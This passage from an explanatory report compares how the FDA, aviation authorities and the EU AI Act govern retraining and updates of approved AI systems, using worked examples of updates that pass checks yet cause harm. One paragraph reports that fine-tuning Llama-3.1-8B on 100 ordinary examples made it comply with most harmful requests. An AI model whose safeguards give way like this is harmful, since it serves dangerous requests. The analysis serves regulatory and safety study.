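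The FDA thus approves a procedure along with one set of weights, much as Thomas and colleagues prove something about a training procedure instead of its result. However, whether a plan bounds the probability of releasing a bad version depends on the tests in its protocol.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper, which proposed an early form of these plans, describes hypothetical software for an intensive care unit. The software reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects signs of instability. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. If a retrained version achieves this in the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without another review. If the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise this under the plan, because early warning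 is a new use that nobody has reviewed.

A plan also doesn't cover a change made by a method other than the one in the protocol, or a version that fails the agreed tests. If a version fails, the manufacturer has to keep the old one in use or try again. If a change isn't in the plan, the ordinary rules apply, and the manufacturer must judge whether the change is significant enough to need a new application.

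The FDA's stated aim is to support repeated improvement while keeping a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Delaying an update can also harm patients. Suppose hospitals that use the alarm software see 10,000 emergencies a year, the current version misses 4% of them, and a retrained version would miss 3%. If a new application takes six months, the current version will miss about 50 more emergencies in that time than the retrained one would have.

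**What the agreed tests can miss.** Suppose the protocol requires a new version to detect at least 95% of emergencies, and the test set contains 1,000 of them, including 40 in patients with pacemakers.

| Version | Detected, with pacemaker | Detected, without pacemaker | Detected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 38 of 40 | 922 of 960 | 96.0% |
| Retrained | 20 of 40 | 945 of 960 | 96.5% |

The retrained version passes with a better score than the old one, but it now misses half of the emergencies in patients with pacemakers. A separate requirement for those patients would have stopped it. The FDA sees the protocol before any retraining, so its reviewers can ask for such a requirement, but only if they or the manufacturer think of these patients. Forty cases also give only rough evidence, and repeated testing on the same cases weakens it further, as in any series of updates.

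### Why aircraft software is frozen

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) describes a harder case, in which software changes its behaviour during flight. The study was for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but its findings aren't FAA policy. Engineers had used adaptive systems in industrial plants and missile guidance, but not in civil aviation.

The study focused mainly on DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities use for airborne software, and its predecessor, DO-178B. This kind of safety assurance relies on people being able to specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before the system operates. A system that learns as it runs may behave in ways that nobody could have examined before take-off.

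The example network's program multiplies, adds and applies ReLU, using the same instructions whatever the weights are. Engineers can trace each instruction to a requirement and run all of them with a handful of tests. But if the system adjusts a and b in flight, this work doesn't show whether y stays below 1, because that depends on the weights. Before take-off, the engineers could still verify limits on the learning, such as a fixed range for each weight or a guard on the output, but not what the network learns in flight.

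Wilkinson and colleagues found it extremely difficult to say how far the existing software process applies to adaptive systems in general, because such systems differ so much, but they thought it possible for a specific system. One of the two research teams therefore went through the objectives of DO-178C for a single adaptive controller and recorded how adaptation affected each one. They also proposed objectives for the system as a whole, and recommended that engineers consider adaptation from the system level down instead of leaving it to the people who check the software.

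The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* still describes systems that learn their abilities as a new challenge. It distinguishes learned AI, whose behaviour is fixed before it is used, from learning AI, which continues to change during use.

The March 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, which excludes those that keep learning in service. The paper gives applicants early guidance but isn't binding law. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, written three years earlier by Delseny and other industry specialists, also covers only learning that ends before a system enters service. It treats this as a reasonable first step towards certification and barely discusses maintenance. So the restriction partly reflects what engineers currently know how to assess.

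Developers can still replace a frozen model with a retrained one on the ground. The new version needs its own evidence because EASA asks for "learning assurance", which means showing, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the resulting model meets its requirements, generalizes to new data and is robust. New training data or a new training run affects all of this. In *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, Christensen (2025) proposes a development cycle based on this idea, in which engineers use information from operations to re-evaluate and improve the trained part with each iteration.

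Air traffic control already has rules for all changes, whether to equipment, software, procedures or staff, and the authority approves each change as a whole. The organisation that directs the traffic must assess whether the change is safe. Organisations that supply supporting services, such as communications, must show that the service will behave as specified and continue to do so.

### Limits that freezing doesn't remove

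Aviation engineers give each piece of airborne software an assurance level based on the harm its failure could cause, with A for the most serious. For now, EASA will accept trained components only at level C or below, even if their weights never change. If the training used unlabelled data, it will accept them only at level D. These limits exclude any trained component whose failure could destroy an aircraft. EASA says it set them because there is little experience with its guidance in operation, and because nobody has yet worked out how an applicant could meet some of the harder objectives for the highest levels.

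A guard might limit the harm from a network's failures. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) notes that system design can make the AI less critical, for instance by adding safety monitors, built with traditional techniques, that bound the behaviour of the whole system. EASA seems more cautious. It does not want the assurance level reduced for anything inside the component that contains the trained model, but will reconsider this after more experience.

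Freezing the software also does not address changes outside it. For example, Ariane 5's inertial units ran unchanged code on a new trajectory. To address such changes, EASA asks applicants to define an operational domain, the conditions in which the system may work, including places and weather. It also requires recorded data for continuous safety monitoring. The operational domain has the same role as φ in the first section's verification theorem.

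EASA is turning its guidance into regulation. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers training on labelled and unlabelled data, with other techniques to follow, and a second proposal was due in 2026.

In June 2026, a new draft of the concept paper (EASA, 2026) extended it to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. Accepting reinforcement learning does not require accepting learning in service, because an agent can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then be frozen before its first flight.

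In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists model updates among the things to which AI systems may be sensitive, and includes change management in the evidence that authorities should consider. It also says that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output. The same reasoning would favour incremental verification, because a company that proved the critical property again for every retrained network would have less need to show that its training software is reliable, at least for that property.

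### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to many industries. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, as well as safety components of some regulated products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider, usually the company that develops it, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness, among others.

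The provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. In the Act as adopted in 2024, a change to a system already on the market counts as substantial if

the first assessment did not foresee or plan it, **and** it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

The table applies this to a system that ranks job applicants.

| Change | Planned in the first assessment? | Substantial? |
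|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining, with accuracy inside the documented limits | Yes | No |
| Unplanned retraining after which the system still meets every requirement | No | No |
| Unplanned retraining after which accuracy is too low | No | Yes |
| Using the rankings to decide whom to dismiss | No | Yes |

If another company makes a substantial modification, it takes over the provider's duties for the modified system.

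The first row relies on an exception for systems that continue to learn after their release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant. The exception removes the need for a new assessment, but the requirements still apply. A provider whose system drifts below the required accuracy breaks the rules even if the retraining was planned. Providers of systems that continue to learn must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs later influence its inputs.

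The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give the reason for the exception. EU product law has long treated a sufficiently changed product as a new one. But a learning system keeps changing, so without an exception the provider would need to have it assessed again and again.

This resembles the FDA's plan, but the FDA reviews every plan before the device reaches the market. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. So the company that wants to retrain the system also writes the description of which retraining needs no new assessment, and an authority might not look at that description until something has gone wrong.

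These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 law known as the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Act treats aviation separately, requiring aviation rules to take account of its requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's proposal responds to those requirements. The duty to reassess after a substantial modification is in another part of the Act, so changes to aircraft still go through aviation's own procedures.

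### A compute threshold for fine-tuned models

The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, whatever people use them for. Providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk.

Thousands of companies fine-tune models that someone else made, and the European Commission had to say which of them become providers themselves. Its guidelines of July 2025 answer that a company becomes one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission uses compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. The company counts as a provider if

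compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original model

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. A company above the threshold has to document only its own modification.

The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it from the number of weights and the amount of data, without having to agree on a test with anyone. A low threshold would have made thousands of small companies do a provider's paperwork. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

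However, compute is an almost useless signal that safety behaviour may have changed. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so if a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, someone who fine-tunes all the weights would reach the threshold at 5 trillion. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B comply with most harmful requests. If each example had 200 tokens and the model saw it five times, that would be 100,000 tokens, or one fifty-millionth of the threshold.

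The threshold determines who has a model provider's duties. It was not designed to detect such damage. A company that builds a high-risk system from a fine-tuned model has to meet the requirements for that system however much compute it used. But many chatbots are not high-risk systems, and a company that fine-tunes a model for one of these and stays below the threshold has no duty as a model provider to repeat the original developer's safety tests.

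### A harmful update that passes every check

In the first section, retraining raised a from 1.2 to 1.6, which broke the limit y ≤ 1. This example shows how the other triggers can fail.

The network's intended purpose didn't change, because it still turned a sensor reading into a motor command for the same motor in the same machine. A trigger based on intended purpose therefore doesn't cover retraining for the same purpose, which can do as much damage as a new purpose. Regulators still have good reason to consider purpose, because evidence that a system suits one use may be of little help in judging another, and a manufacturer can usually tell when it is selling a product for a new use.

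The error on the new data fell to zero and the four old tests still passed, so a change control plan that required only these measurements would have allowed the release. Regulators rely on measured performance because it concerns what the device does for its users and can be used for systems that nobody can verify. However, it covers only the cases someone chose to measure.

The AI Act's definition seems better because it depends on whether the change affects compliance, but the provider can't apply it without doing the same check that a new assessment would have contained. If the retraining was unplanned and the limit on y was part of meeting the robustness requirement, the modification was substantial. A provider that looks only at accuracy on the new data will miss this and conclude in good faith that nothing substantial has changed.

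Under EASA's approach, this update triggers a review because a network with a different a is no longer the frozen one. The harmless update from 1.2 to 1.3 also triggers a review, so some of the required work will be unnecessary. The approach only ensures that someone looks at the new version, and if that person runs the four old tests, the retrained network passes again.

All of these rules allow a better check. In a change control plan, or in the documentation of predetermined changes under the AI Act, a manufacturer could require every retrained version to satisfy y ≤ 1 for all x between 0 and 1, with a verifier proving this before release. For the example network, that proof takes two short calculations. For a system with a guard, the plan could permit any retraining that leaves the guard and its assumptions unchanged. A developer who adapts a language model can't promise a proof, but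 could commit in advance to a fixed set of harmful requests, a fixed judge and several training runs with different random seeds, and could include questions unrelated to the new task.
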